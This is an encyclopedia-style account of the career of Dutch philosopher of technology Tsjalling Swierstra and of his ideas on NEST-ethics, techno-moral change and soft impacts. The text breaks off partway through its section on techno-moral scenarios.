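# Tsjalling Swierstra: career and work in the ethics of new technology

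## Education, posts and public roles

Tsjalling Swierstra, born in Zutphen in 1960, is a Dutch philosopher of technology and professor of philosophy at Maastricht University. He works on the ethics of new and emerging science and technology (NEST), a label for fields such as genomics and nanotechnology while most of their effects are still to come. He returns to three ideas in this work. With Arie Rip he described NEST-ethics, the stock of moral arguments that recur in debates about new technologies. With Marianne Boenink, Dirk Stemerding and others he developed the idea of techno-moral change, in which technology and morality shape each other. With Hedwig te Molder he wrote about soft impacts, effects that are hard to quantify, that people do not agree are harmful, or that a technology causes only indirectly, such as a change in how people relate to others or to themselves.

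### Studies and dissertation

Swierstra studied philosophy and political science in Amsterdam and Groningen, according to his member profile at 4TU.Ethics and Technology, a research centre of the Dutch technical universities. He was working at Groningen's faculty of philosophy in March 1995, according to the author note to his short article *Een koud bad* (1995).

Sources conflict on the doctorate. Maastricht University's *Prof Dr T.E. Swierstra* gives 1998, at Groningen, for the dissertation *De sofocratische verleiding* (The Sophocratic Temptation), which was nominated for a prize for the best political science dissertation. The University of Amsterdam's *prof. dr. T.E. Swierstra*, an entry in a register of professors, gives a Groningen doctorate in social philosophy in 1991, under a title that translates as "The relation between theoretical rationality, practical rationality and power".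 The later date has better support, because Kok Agora published *De sofocratische verleiding* in 1998 and Engelen (1999), in *Schuldig idealisme*, a review for the Dutch journal *Kennis & Methode*, called the book Swierstra's dissertation. The title in the Amsterdam register describes the subject of the 1998 book almost exactly, so it may be an earlier title for the same project, but this is a guess that only Groningen's degree record could confirm.

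Swierstra's dissertation is about practical reason, the capacity to work out what to do in private life or politics, and theoretical reason, the capacity to work out what is true, for which science is the usual model. He argued that the dominant accounts of practical reason were still shaped by outdated empiricist or rationalist pictures of science.

If sound political judgement has to resemble science as philosophers once imagined it, detached and free of personal interest, then very few people are capable of it, and government by experts starts to look reasonable. The title refers to this temptation of "sophocracy", or rule by the wise, a term Swierstra shared with Karl Popper.

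In Engelen's reconstruction, Swierstra began from two principles. The democracy principle is that people are competent to judge their own affairs. The modernity principle is that existing arrangements are neither good nor necessary just because they exist, so people can set out to change them. Accepting or rejecting each principle gives four attitudes to politics.

| | Accepts the democracy principle | Rejects the democracy principle |
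|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the modernity principle** | Idealist (Kant, Bentham, Popper, Habermas) | Expert or "sophocrat" (Plato, Le Corbusier, Lenin) |
| **Rejects the modernity principle** | Conservative (Burke, Oakeshott, Scruton) | Cynic (Machiavelli, Pareto, Michels) |

Swierstra sided with the idealists but spent much of the book showing that their best philosophers had given in to the temptation too. Kant's standard of autonomous reason is so strict that only a few detached thinkers could meet it. Bentham told individuals to pursue their own satisfaction but demanded complete disinterest from administrators, which disqualifies those individuals from governing. Popper attacked Plato's philosopher-kings, yet left citizens with little more than a check, after the fact, on what experts had decided the citizens wanted. Habermas came closest to resisting it, because he based truth on dialogue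 that anyone can in principle join, but his conditions for a proper dialogue excluded most people.

One way to stop science from giving politics an impossible ideal is to describe science more realistically. For this Swierstra turned to Bruno Latour, a French scholar of scientific practice, who treated reason and power as inseparable and scientific truth as whatever wins the contest. But if being right only means winning, a democrat has no argument against whoever is strongest. Swierstra also objected that Latour left no room for the moral self-restraint that democracy requires, in which goals are always subordinate to democratic means. He therefore ended the book with a different conception of practical reason, drawn mostly from the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. People who reason in this way aim at mutual understanding and can accept a temporary compromise. They keep reason and power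 apart while admitting that power plays a part in every deliberation, and they treat the outcome as binding on everyone who took part.

Engelen shared the book's political sympathies but thought it achieved rather little. He pointed out that practical skill has a long tradition of its own, and that Swierstra could have started there without going through Kant and Latour. His more serious complaint was that the book leaves the problem of expertise unsolved. People do differ in what they know, public questions are complicated, and most citizens have neither the time nor the desire to study them. Engelen thought the remedy had to be institutional: an accessible public sphere, a varied press, a fairer spread of political resources, and easier access to counter-expertise. This is a fair criticism of the book as a contribution to democratic theory. Much of Swierstra's later work, from writing scenarios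 for public events to advising on research programmes, looks like an attempt to address this problem in practice, whether or not he saw it that way.

### Twente and the turn to technology

Swierstra joined the philosophy department of the University of Twente in 1996, where he taught ethics, social philosophy and philosophy of technology. As associate professor he set up the research line "Ethics and Politics of Emerging Technologies", and according to Maastricht University he coined the term "techno-moral change" in these years. His interest in Latour continued for a while. Judging by its title, his article *Anti-Platonisme in de ethiek* (1998) is about what Latour's studies of science mean for ethics.

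Swierstra's work on technology began with *From Critique to Responsibility* (1997), an essay from his second year at Twente. He had noticed that the Dutch media were suddenly full of moral questions about technology, including cloned animals, patents on living things, mad cow disease and privacy. Universities and engineering societies were taking up the same questions. So was the state, through technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it, often while people can still change it. The Dutch education minister had set up the Rathenau Institute to do this work and to start public debate on controversial developments. Swierstra asked how these debates differed from the arguments about science and society of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and why.

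Swierstra begins his answer with how the debate about technology had changed. The older debate had five themes, which he listed as "Auschwitz, Hiroshima, the environment, the conveyor belt, and technocracy". Each stood for a way technology might destroy humanity or hollow it out: evil turned into routine administration, nuclear war, an exhausted planet, workers reduced to machine parts, and citizens reduced to objects of manipulation. By the 1990s people were asking whether animals have intrinsic value, how to weigh safety against privacy, and when it is right to end a pregnancy because the fetus is severely handicapped. Moral philosophers have discussed such questions about the good life since antiquity, and Swierstra thought that biotechnology, medicine and automation had themselves forced them on the public.

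The change of subject also changed the form of the argument. Nobody defends atomic war or the destruction of the environment, so as long as survival was the issue, both sides could take the values for granted and argue about whether a given technology really threatened them. Swierstra called this "critique". He reserved the word "ethical" for situations in which the norms themselves need thought, because they conflict, because applying them leads to obvious injustice, or because no norm yet exists for a new question. He argued that technology debates had become ethical in this sense partly because technology was now so much a part of daily life that being for or against it no longer made much sense. The line between the makers of technology and its watchers, a distinction he took from the Dutch researcher Jaap Jelsma, was blurring. For example, people worried about computers and privacy were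 airing their worries on the Internet.

Responsibility was also shifting from the government to individuals. The watchers had once hoped the government would restrain industry, and the makers had assumed that whatever the law did not forbid was allowed. Now consumers were told to buy more consciously, and engineers were told that they shared responsibility for the social consequences of their designs. Professional codes and ethics committees were meant to help them. Swierstra gave two contrasting explanations. One was the political success of the right, which prefers to talk about individuals instead of structures, at a time when governments were finding it harder to steer people with laws and money. The other was what he called a "democratization of moral authority", in which citizens no longer left questions of right and wrong to priests and officials, and expected the powerful to answer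 to them.

The essay is a sketch supported by well-chosen examples. It does not count articles or study particular debates, and Swierstra himself described the trends as extrapolations. He thought that environmental argument was losing its apocalyptic tone, but climate change has since brought survival back into the debate, and in more recent work he asks how far the morals that humans have evolved can cope with problems on the scale of global warming. His claim that norms had themselves become a subject of debate has held up better, and his later work depends on it. If a new technology can unsettle a norm, someone assessing that technology cannot simply treat today's norms as a fixed standard.

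He also postponed judging whether the ethical turn was a good thing, but warned that it could turn social problems into private ones and burden the individual engineer with a responsibility "that far exceeds her influence".

An ethics of new technology has to allow for changes in its own standards, as pragmatist ethics does. Pragmatists, drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, see moral rules as working solutions to problems that people actually had, and expect people to revise them when they stop working. For example, doctors could treat a stopped heart as the sign of death until ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating in a patient whose brain had irreversibly stopped functioning. The old rule could then no longer settle whether such a patient was dead. Swierstra edited *Pragmatist Ethics for a Technological Culture* (2002) with Jozef Keulartz, Michiel Korthals and Maartje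 Schermer. Maastricht University calls his approach "Heracleitan" technology ethics, after Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who held that everything flows, and describes it as anti-foundationalist, meaning it does not rest on any principle supposed to stand outside history. The obvious difficulty is how to judge a technology by standards that the technology may itself change.

### Amsterdam, Maastricht and the current post

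On 15 September 2009 Swierstra took up a special chair in philosophy and ethics in the life sciences from a humanistic perspective, in the University of Amsterdam's science faculty. Outside bodies can endow such chairs in the Netherlands, and the Stichting Socrates, a humanist foundation, endowed this one. The University of Amsterdam gives no end date for the appointment. In 2010 Maastricht appointed him full professor of philosophy, and he headed the philosophy department of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences from then until 2020.

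Several undated profiles still present him as head of department, including those from 4TU.Ethics and Technology, NTNU (*Tsjalling Swierstra*) and the publisher Boom (*Tsjalling Swierstra*). Their wording must date from between 2010 and 2020, and the other posts they list are best dated to that period too. In those years he was adjunct professor at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim, director of his faculty's graduate school, and chair of the Dutch Society of the Philosophy of Medicine. He also directed a new Centre for the Ethics and Politics of Emerging Technologies, which kept the name of the Twente research line.

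The most recent dated evidence of Swierstra's position is *Seminar* (2025), a notice for his talk on 14 October 2025 at iHub, a Dutch research hub on digitalisation and society. It lists him as professor of philosophy at Maastricht. The talk was on soft impacts and techno-moral change, so he was still working on both ideas then.

### Reports, grants and committees

Swierstra wrote much of this philosophy on commission. The Rathenau Institute regularly paid him for reports and techno-moral scenarios, which are stories about a possible future in which both a technology and the moral views around it have changed. He wrote scenarios for public events on genomics, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. An early book, *Klonen in de polder* (Cloning in the Polder), had appeared by August 2002, when the author note to his *Ethiek op zijn plaats zetten* listed it alongside his dissertation.

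Research funders supported the more theoretical side. The grants that Maastricht University lists run from 2002 to 2015:

| Year | Funder | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | NWO (Dutch Research Council) | Genomics |
| 2005 | NWO | Development of techno-moral scenarios |
| 2006 | NWO | Normative implications of non-invasive technology |
| 2007 | Centre of Excellence for Technology Ethics | Bionanotechnology |
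| 2008 | ZonMw (health research funder) | Introducing NEST-ethics to policy makers |
| 2009 | NWO | Responsible innovation in food technology |
| 2010 | NanoNextNL (nanotechnology programme) | Conceptualising and imagining techno-moral change |
| 2011 | Maastricht University | Public reception of neuroscience |
| 2012 | NWO | Medical ethics and clinical research practice |
| 2014 | Maastricht University | Sustainable care and justice |
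| 2015 | NWO | Long-term stakeholdership in smart cities |

Swierstra's subjects followed the technologies that were attracting public money and worry at the time. He moved from genomics to nanotechnology to neuroscience within ten years, which put him in a good position to notice what stayed the same from one to the next. This helps to explain why his three main ideas are general.

Swierstra also sat on bodies that advise on research and regulation. Maastricht University lists, without years, the subcommittee on ethical and societal aspects of the Dutch Committee for Genetic Modification, the steering committee of a programme on innovative medical devices, and the programme committee for NWO's scheme on responsible innovation. Responsible innovation refers to attempts to bring social and ethical concerns into research while it is under way. NTNU also lists the national Advisory Committee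 on Health Research, before 2020. He co-founded the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, which began publication in 2014, and has served on the editorial boards of two Dutch philosophy journals, *Krisis* and *Filosofie en Praktijk*. With Simone van der Burg he edited *Ethics on the Laboratory Floor* (2013), a collection about ethicists who work alongside scientists during research instead of judging the results afterwards.

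Swierstra also writes about political and social questions. Maastricht University says he regularly publishes articles on the drawbacks of individual choice as an ideal, the causes of polarisation in society, and the drawbacks of meritocracy, in which talent and effort decide who gets ahead. In 2008 he and the sociologist Evelien Tonkens edited a Dutch collection on meritocracy, *De beste de baas?* (roughly, "Should the best be in charge?"). He had raised a similar question about philosophers and experts in his dissertation. The subject also relates to the worry at the end of the 1997 essay, since people who believe that everyone gets what they deserve will tend to treat a social problem as a personal failing. The research project that NTNU describes, again from before 2020, combines his political and technological interests by examining how citizens can exert democratic control over digital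 technologies that already shape how democracy works.

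## Recurring moral arguments about new technology

In the mid-2000s many people were calling for a "nano-ethics", a branch of ethics for nanotechnology similar to bioethics. Swierstra and Arie Rip replied in "Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics", in the first issue of the journal *NanoEthics* in 2007. They argued that nanotechnology raises few moral questions of its own, and that most of the arguments people were making about it recur with every new technology.

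Rip, a colleague of Swierstra's at Twente, studied how technologies develop and how far people can steer them. Two of the article's main ideas come from his earlier research. One is that a technology becomes hard to change because firms, regulators and users have committed themselves to it, not because it follows an inner logic. The other is that modern societies expect every new technology to have supporters and opponents, which pushes people into those roles almost regardless of what the technology is.

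Nanotechnology is an umbrella term for work on matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, in fields such as electronics and medicine that have little else in common. Smaller and faster devices may make an old problem such as privacy more pressing without changing the problem itself. Focus groups and citizen juries on nanotechnology therefore produced reports that could have been about any new technology. Critics questioned the point of holding them, but Swierstra and Rip treated the similarity as a finding.

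Others came to similar conclusions. Brownsword (2009), in *Nanoethics*, set out a basic pattern of ethical argument that applies to any emerging technology. Bacchini (2013), in *Is Nanotechnology Giving Rise to New Ethical Problems?*, argued that nanotechnology produces only new instances of old problems, though some may need new moral standards or tools of analysis. Swierstra and Rip thought that the unpredictable effects of very small size did raise some questions specific to nanotechnology.

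### Cold morality and hot ethics

Swierstra and Rip worked from pragmatist ethics and stressed that people mostly follow moral rules as routines, without noticing them. For example, the thought of killing an annoying colleague never occurs to a normal person. They called this unnoticed routine "cold" morality. It becomes "hot" ethics when people start to question it, for instance because someone has broken a rule. Swierstra had used the word "ethical" in much the same sense in 1997. Swierstra and Rip wrote that in debates about technology, health and economic growth were usually cold values, while the use of embryonic stem cells was hot.

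New technologies provoke moral debate. One example from Swierstra's work is a chip that regular visitors to nightclubs in Barcelona and Rotterdam could have implanted under the skin to get in and pay without a wallet. The chip raises the question of what sort of identity people want to build for themselves, which few had needed to ask before.

Under Swierstra and Rip's definition, someone who promotes a technology takes an ethical position just as much as someone who wants to restrict it. So does someone who calls a risk purely technical, because that treats the question of whether to run the risk at all as settled. This definition is broader than everyday usage, in which "ethical" often just means "good" and people tend to think of ethics as something that holds technology back.

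### Arguments about technology and morality in general

When a technology is very new, nobody knows enough to argue about its effects, so people argue about how to approach it. Promoters often tell funders and the public that it cannot be stopped, like a train. Swierstra and Rip remark that a train needs tracks that people have laid. A more recent version of the promoters' argument is that if we do not develop the technology, our competitors will. Among themselves, promoters are less fatalistic and discuss how to avoid repeating with nanotechnology the mistakes made with the public over biotechnology. Outsiders also tend to see technology as a force of its own. "It'll get out of the cage I'm sure," said a participant in one focus group. Rip's research suggests a position in between, in which people have some influence early on, when the issues are still unclear, and much less once everyone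 has adjusted to a particular design.

People also argue about how new the technology is. Promoters announce a revolution to attract money and allies. Critics agree that it is new, and add that nobody can therefore know what it will do. Promoters then often play down the novelty, saying that soot has always contained nanoparticles, twins are natural clones, and schooling is already a form of human enhancement. They argue that if we accept the old thing, we must accept the new one to be consistent.

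Critics can reverse this argument from precedent and use it to question the accepted practice. If cloning farm animals would wrongly turn living things into commodities, perhaps factory farming already does, and anyone worried about toxic nanotubes should also worry about exhaust fumes. Consistency alone does not determine which of the two judgements has to change.

Promoters who admit that a technology offends current morality can reply that people will get used to it. Some people greeted Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), as a miracle and others as a monster, and IVF is now ordinary. The contraceptive pill is the other standard example. The Dutch Embryo Act allowed for such a change. Section 24 prohibits creating embryos for research, but section 33.2 requires a reassessment after five years to see whether moral views have shifted.

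Opponents describe the same process as moral corruption. They may warn of a slippery slope, in which an acceptable step leads to unacceptable ones, or of the technology spreading to places where it does not belong, as when tiny sensors that monitor the body come into use outside the hospital and turn everyday life into a medical matter. Swierstra and Rip thought both sides turn to these arguments late, when more direct ones have failed. Neither side's argument is conclusive. People's acceptance of IVF does not prove that they were right to accept it, and the slippery slope argument holds only if people cannot stop partway.

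### Four families of argument

Swierstra and Rip sorted the remaining arguments by the moral standard they appeal to: consequences, rights and duties, justice, or the good life. Debates usually open with consequences, because developers need support and make promises to get it. Critics can challenge a promise in three ways:

- **Is it plausible?** Some optimists predicted that people would learn French by having a chip implanted in the brain. Sceptics pointed to the comical results of the translation software of the time as a sign of how complex language is.
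- **Is it worth the cost?** The benefits may be real but smaller than the risks to health or the environment.
- **Is it a benefit at all?** Cochlear implants promised to let deaf people hear, and the deaf community, which has its own culture and language, contested the idea that this was an improvement.

In arguments over consequences, a technology's developers usually have stronger evidence than its critics. Developers tend to have particular users in mind, so at least some of the benefits are clear. The harms are often speculative and distant, and would fall on people nobody can yet identify. If a technology may go ahead until someone shows that it does harm, critics have to prove their case with the weaker evidence.

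Arguments from rights and duties can override good consequences, which is why cruel medical experiments are banned even if they would be useful. Such arguments can also support a technology, for instance by appealing to the duty to relieve suffering or the right to choose for oneself. An opponent can reply that another principle matters more, that the principle does not apply to this case, or that it supports the opposite conclusion. Freedom of choice, for example, can be a reason to let parents enhance their children, but it can also be a reason to forbid enhancement, because in a competitive society other parents will feel forced to follow once some do it. Swierstra and Rip noticed that this argument against enhancement has the same structure as "our competitors will do it", since both take competition as a given.

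Swierstra and Arie Rip found that justice got only passing mention in the nanotechnology debate, and they attributed this to how speculative the effects still were. The usual worry is a gap between rich and poor. Promoters answer that the benefits will trickle down, and critics reply that the poor may become better off and still fall further behind. Most people who raise the issue want the technology redirected towards the needs of poor countries, and few want to stop it.

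Arguments about the good life concern what sort of people we want to be and what sort of world we want to live in. They often take the form of stories. Promoters of new technology favour the story of Prometheus, who stole fire for humanity, while sceptics prefer those of Icarus or Frankenstein. Some sceptics appeal to limits set by God or nature. Others argue that people would not flourish in a world that obeyed their every wish, because they need one that can resist and surprise them.

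Promoters sometimes answer these arguments directly, as when they say that making technology is human nature. More often they say that such beliefs are respectable as private opinions but have no place in a public decision. This reply excludes the argument from the debate without showing that it is flawed. It also assumes that the matter is private, which is doubtful when a technology changes the world for people who never chose to use it. Swierstra and Rip added that the border between public rules and private ideals is open to dispute. In a society where most people believe in a God-given natural order, limits based on that order count as rules for everyone.

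### The nanoparticle debate

According to Swierstra and Rip, a debate typically starts with consequences, widens to the other three families of argument when critics find that their concerns do not fit under consequences, and then narrows back to consequences because these are easier to manage. Scientists can then carry on as long as they look into side effects. The debate about nanoparticles is their main example.

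Philip Bond, the US Under-Secretary of Commerce, made this promise at a workshop held by the reinsurance company Swiss Re in December 2004. He said that nanotechnology could help feed the hungry and clean up pollution, and even spoke of "enabling the blind to see and the deaf to hear". He argued that halting it would therefore be unethical. Little in this argument is specific to nanotechnology.

Critics began objecting to nanoparticles well before this speech. The first warnings, in the late 1990s, rested on very little evidence and a comparison with asbestos. In 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on producing the particles. The debate turned bitter, and some people disputed the critics' right to speak at all. That same year Greenpeace UK published a fairly balanced report that discussed opportunities as well as risks. Two prominent supporters of nanotechnology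 still attacked it as misleading propaganda and "industrial terrorism". Swierstra and Rip attributed this reaction more to Greenpeace's reputation than to what it had written.

At this point people were still arguing about whether a society should avoid dangers it cannot foresee or experiment and learn. Swierstra and Rip thought that this argument ended when a 2004 report by Swiss Re found wide acceptance. Funders then paid for research on the risks of nanoparticles, and government agencies looked for ways to regulate them. This was a partial success for the critics, but the debate narrowed to how large the health and environmental risks were. Hardly anyone asked whether products containing nanoparticles were worth having. Greenpeace UK and some concerned nanoscientists noticed this and started to raise the question again.

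The call for a moratorium came more than a year before Bond's speech, so events did not exactly follow the order in the scheme. Swierstra and Rip chose the case as an illustration, so it cannot show how often debates follow the scheme. *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, a literature review by Ferrari (2010), offers some support. Ferrari found that, as in bioethics, arguments from consequences were set against arguments from principle and usually prevailed. Many writers then treated other issues, such as distributive justice and human enhancement, as questions about how much risk to accept.

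It is less clear that the focus on risk is a mistake. In *The Newness of Nanoethics and the Consequentialist Bias*, Bacchini agreed that risk had taken up too much of the debate, but thought this was hard to avoid. He argued that people can set consequences aside only if they can assume these will stay within a known range, which nobody can assume about nanotechnology. Swierstra and Rip drew a different lesson from the same uncertainty. Because any new step at the nanoscale may bring unexpected benefits or hazards, they held that no stable verdict based on consequences is possible for nanotechnology as a whole, and that regulators would have to monitor and learn as they went. The two points are compatible, because deep uncertainty makes it hard to reach any moral verdict in advance.

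### Devices that act by themselves

Swierstra and Rip also discussed devices that act without human intervention. Speed bumps and seat-belt warnings already influence how people drive, but they are passive. An active device inside the body might detect and correct the wrong level of a substance, or attack cells it had identified as cancerous. Driver-assistance systems that prevent a dangerous lane change are also active, but each is installed in a particular car, where people can trace it. The nano-enabled systems that researchers envisaged would move about, and Swierstra and Rip thought people could not benefit from these systems without risking havoc.

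Some researchers had already proposed a moratorium on independently active microsystems for the battlefield. The usual objection is that a moratorium also stops people from learning about the technology. Swierstra and Rip did not take sides but pointed out that learning becomes more complicated when a device has, in a sense, its own agency. They did not regard this problem as unique to nanotechnology.

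Responsibility is also hard to assign. When researchers at the electronics company Philips were asked how new diagnostic devices might change responsibilities in medicine, they said that this was not their business and that others should look into it later. By then, the design of the devices may already have largely determined how those responsibilities change.

### Struggle instead of consensus

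Better communication will not remove such dilemmas, because each option brings its own problems. Swierstra and Rip therefore rejected the model of the agora, the Athenian marketplace where citizens supposedly reached agreement through argument alone. They preferred the model of an arena, in which parties with different interests compete, some win and others lose, and the best result is a workable compromise. In a democracy the contestants still need legitimacy, and to get it they have to argue as if they were in an agora. Here the article draws on Swierstra's dissertation, in which he also tried to make room for power in politics without reducing reason to power. Swierstra and Rip thought struggle can be productive because it makes people examine each other's views and recognise that their own may be wrong.

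An arena also favours the parties with the most money and influence, and the article has little to offer the weaker ones. Brey (2017) raised a related objection in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, a survey of methods. He counted Swierstra and Rip's work among the participatory and deliberative approaches, and argued that serious deliberation between equals is hard to achieve when interests and power distort it. Swierstra and Rip expected such distortion, so the objection does little to weaken their description of how debates go, though it gives more reason to doubt that the result will be fair.

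Brey also complained that these approaches lack adequate methods for anticipating future moral issues. Swierstra and his colleagues had already begun to work on this in *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009), which treats the recurring arguments as a "grammar" for imagining future controversies.

### Testing the scheme

Tissue engineering combines cells with supporting materials to grow living tissue for repairing the body. It is a useful test of whether the scheme holds for new technologies in general, because Swierstra and Rip did not have it in mind and it had caused little public controversy. De Vries, Oerlemans and colleagues, in *Ethical Aspects of Tissue Engineering* (2008), noted that it had not figured prominently in public debate, apart from the use of embryonic stem cells. Oerlemans and other colleagues later compared the discussion of tissue engineering with the NEST-ethics scheme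 and found that most of the discussion came from experts.

Arguments about consequences were by far the most common. Many papers contained arguments for and against the technology based on principles, rights and duties. Arguments about justice appeared only occasionally. Some good-life arguments appeared, but others, such as explicit appeals to limits, were rare. Arguments about how tissue engineering and morality might change each other were missing. Oerlemans and colleagues concluded that effects that are hard to quantify, such as changes in habits and perceptions, should get more attention in the debate. A later review, *The Ethical Implications of Tissue Engineering for Regenerative Purposes*, found that such effects on society still received too little attention.

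The prominence of consequences fits the scheme well. The missing arguments may fit it too, because Swierstra and Rip expected people to argue about moral change mainly when other arguments had failed, and a quiet discussion among experts may never reach that point. But the scheme is hard to refute if it is consistent with both the presence and the absence of an argument. A stricter test would be to collect arguments from a debate without the four families in mind, and then count how many fall outside them.

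Oerlemans and colleagues also used the scheme to say what a good debate should contain, but a list of common arguments cannot establish that on its own. An argument may be missing because people overlooked it or because it is weak. A stock argument may be worth investigating even when there is little evidence for it, as the comparison with asbestos was.

Swierstra accepted this limit in a later handbook chapter that restates the scheme for a wider audience. He called the inventory descriptive and asked readers to judge whether it was realistic and complete, not whether they agreed with the arguments. The chapter also adds a fourth way to challenge a promise, which is to point to a better alternative, such as wind and solar power instead of nuclear energy.

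Bacchini does not count a description of this kind as nanoethics. He sees ethics as arguing for or against rival conclusions, and describing what people think about nanotechnology supports none of them. Swierstra had made a similar complaint about others in *Ethics in a Technological Culture* (2004), in which Keulartz, Schermer, Korthals and Swierstra wrote that the most influential research on science, technology and society suffered from a "normative deficit".

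The inventory helps people notice bad arguments, such as when a promoter tells investors that a technology is revolutionary but tells regulators that it is nothing new, or when someone dismisses an objection as a private matter without answering it. People still need evidence and their own moral views to decide whether an objection is right.

People who know the recurring arguments may also simply repeat them. *Moral Arguments in the Debate over Nanotechnologies* (2011) describes a clash of "seemingly preprogrammed arguments and counterarguments" that paralyses rational discussion of whether nanotechnology is socially acceptable. Ferrari complained in 2013 that nanoethics had often become a mere checklist and that the debate was repeating itself. Swierstra answers this kind of worry in his handbook chapter, though he does not name these critics. He wrote that he did not want to replace deliberation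 with ticking boxes, and that people have to judge afresh in each case how plausible the hopes and fears are and how to weigh the principles. Knowing what others have said should help them ask better questions.

The inventory also does not rank the questions by priority. Rip took this up with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), where they warned that the ethics of nanotechnology could end up as "speculative ethics". Rip told the nanotechnology news site Nanowerk (2009) that ethical debates were more concerned with interesting thought experiments about human enhancement than with how to evaluate current developments. He also said that he and Swierstra had argued for reassessing how relevant the moral concerns in circulation were.

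## How technology and morality change each other

Swierstra developed the idea of techno-moral change as an alternative to two views of how new technology affects morals. Some promoters say that people will get used to a new technology, as if morals simply give way to it, while some opponents warn of moral corruption, as if any change must be for the worse. Swierstra thinks both groups are right that the technology will change people's morals.

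Swierstra (2015) defined techno-moral change as the influence of technology and morality on each other. People's values affect what engineers build, such as safer cars or cleaner factories. Technology in turn provokes moral change without causing it. A new device solves some problems and creates others, and routines that people followed without thinking stop working. People then have to find a moral response, but the device does not determine which one they choose. Swierstra writes mostly about technology's effect on morality because he considers the reverse effect well documented.

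A moral consequence in this sense is a change in people's moral standards. A slimming drug would have one if it led people to stop admiring self-control. If the drug damaged people's hearts, that would be morally relevant but not a moral consequence, because people can condemn it by the standards they already have.

### The contraceptive pill

Swierstra's main example is the contraceptive pill. Before the pill, the dominant view in the Netherlands was that sex belonged within marriage and served reproduction. People guarded women's sexuality more closely than men's, and the law did not recognise rape within marriage. In the following decades, sex before marriage became acceptable, couples began to plan their children, women's sexual autonomy became a firm moral principle, and marital rape became a crime.

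In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, Swierstra (2013) explained the pill's effect on sexual morality by noting that moral rules rely on sanctions as well as persuasion. Unmarried women who had sex risked pregnancy and disgrace, and the pill removed much of that risk. It also changed doctors' advice. Most Dutch general practitioners had discouraged contraceptives, which were unreliable, because they did not want to share responsibility for the abortions that might follow. Once a reliable contraceptive existed, the same wish to prevent abortions became a reason to prescribe it.

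The pill did not make this outcome inevitable. In a patriarchal society it could leave women with less power, because they could no longer cite the risk of pregnancy to refuse sex. Some Dutch people still live by the sexual morals of the 1950s, and others had rejected those morals long before the pill. Swierstra therefore describes morality as a force field of competing norms, some of which a technology can strengthen and others weaken. At a conference in Delft he compared morality to a DJ's mixing console, as Vetter (2021) reports in *Changing Values, Changing Technologies*.

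Swierstra sees three possible outcomes once a technology has unsettled a norm. People may reaffirm the old norm, perhaps with a better understanding of it. One could argue, for example, that chastity became a truly moral virtue only when people no longer practised it out of fear of pregnancy. They may reach a new consensus, such as the view that the same sexual standards apply to men and women. Or they may leave the issue unresolved.

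These outcomes cover almost every possibility, so the account does not predict which one will occur. It is hard to tell how much the pill contributed, because it arrived at about the same time as second-wave feminism and a decline in religious authority. *Understanding value change* refers to the pill's "alleged" effect on sexual morality. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* says that scholars had not rigorously investigated technology's role in moral revolutions, though existing research suggested that this role may be considerable. The doctors' change of mind is Swierstra's best evidence, because the link between the device and the new moral judgement is direct.

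### How technology affects moral judgement

Swierstra explains such links with the theory of technological mediation, which the American philosopher Don Ihde and Swierstra's former Twente colleague Peter-Paul Verbeek helped to develop. According to this theory, technologies influence moral judgements by shaping what people perceive and can do.

One way technology changes morality is by making affected people visible or invisible. Television showed people in rich countries the poverty of distant strangers, and ultrasound changed how parents regard a fetus. A bomber crew, by contrast, never sees its victims. The effect can be hard to predict. Drones let people kill from another continent, but an operator who watches a target at length may form an unwanted bond with them.

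Technology also reveals or hides the consequences of what people do. Offering a guest a cigarette used to be good manners. Then X-rays and computer analysis of health statistics helped to show that smoking causes cancer, and the same gesture became shocking. Central heating, by contrast, hides consequences. People who chopped their own wood could see what they were doing to the forest, but few people think of an oil spill when they turn up a thermostat.

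New abilities can create new duties. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Swierstra adds that "can" sometimes implies "ought". Someone who cannot swim has no duty to dive in after a drowning person, but may have a duty to help if a boat is available. Prenatal testing has had a similar effect. The parents of Kelly, a severely disabled child, sued a Dutch hospital that had thought testing unnecessary despite a family history of hereditary disease. Once a test exists, prospective parents may have to justify declining it, even if nobody forces them to take it.

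Technology also changes how people understand themselves and what they regard as a good life. Tests that detect a disease long before symptoms appear raise the question of whether someone can be ill while feeling well. The answer may affect whether that person needs treatment or can get insurance.

In *Designing a Good Life* (2010), Swierstra and Katinka Waelbers, a colleague at Maastricht, turned these mechanisms into a tool for engineers. Verbeek had attributed a "composite" moral agency to people and the technologies they use, but Swierstra and Waelbers put more weight on the difference between the two. Only people have reasons and can reflect on them, and technologies influence human action by changing those reasons. The tool combines three kinds of reason with three moral concerns, which gives nine questions to ask about a design.

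| | What is the case? | What can people do? | What ought people to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stakeholders** | Whom does the user notice? | Who gains or loses power? | Who gains or loses rights? |
| **Consequences** | Which effects can people foresee? | Which effects can people influence? | What are people responsible for? |
| **The good life** | What seems fixed, and what seems open to change? | How free are people to live as they think best? | Which traits count as virtues? |

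Swierstra and Waelbers tried it on Google PowerMeter, an online service that showed households their electricity use and let them share the figures with friends and family. They expected sharing to create a norm of using no more than one's friends do, and to raise privacy questions, for instance about a peak in consumption at two in the morning. They also thought the service might increase consumption, because people might notice how cheap some appliances are to run, and frugal users might become less careful on finding that their friends used more. They suggested that the programmers display savings in carbon dioxide as well as money.

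This advice is useful mainly for its questions. Swierstra and Waelbers stress that a technology can have opposite effects on each of the nine points, so an engineer still needs evidence about users to know which effect to expect. They recommend pilot studies to gather it.

### Techno-moral scenarios

Swierstra worked with Marianne Boenink, a philosopher then at Twente, and Dirk Stemerding, who worked at the Rathenau Institute, to develop a way of imagining such changes in advance. The project description, 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies*, listed three faults in existing scenarios: they dealt with moral questions haphazardly, left out controversy, and assumed that people's moral beliefs would stay the same while everything else changed.

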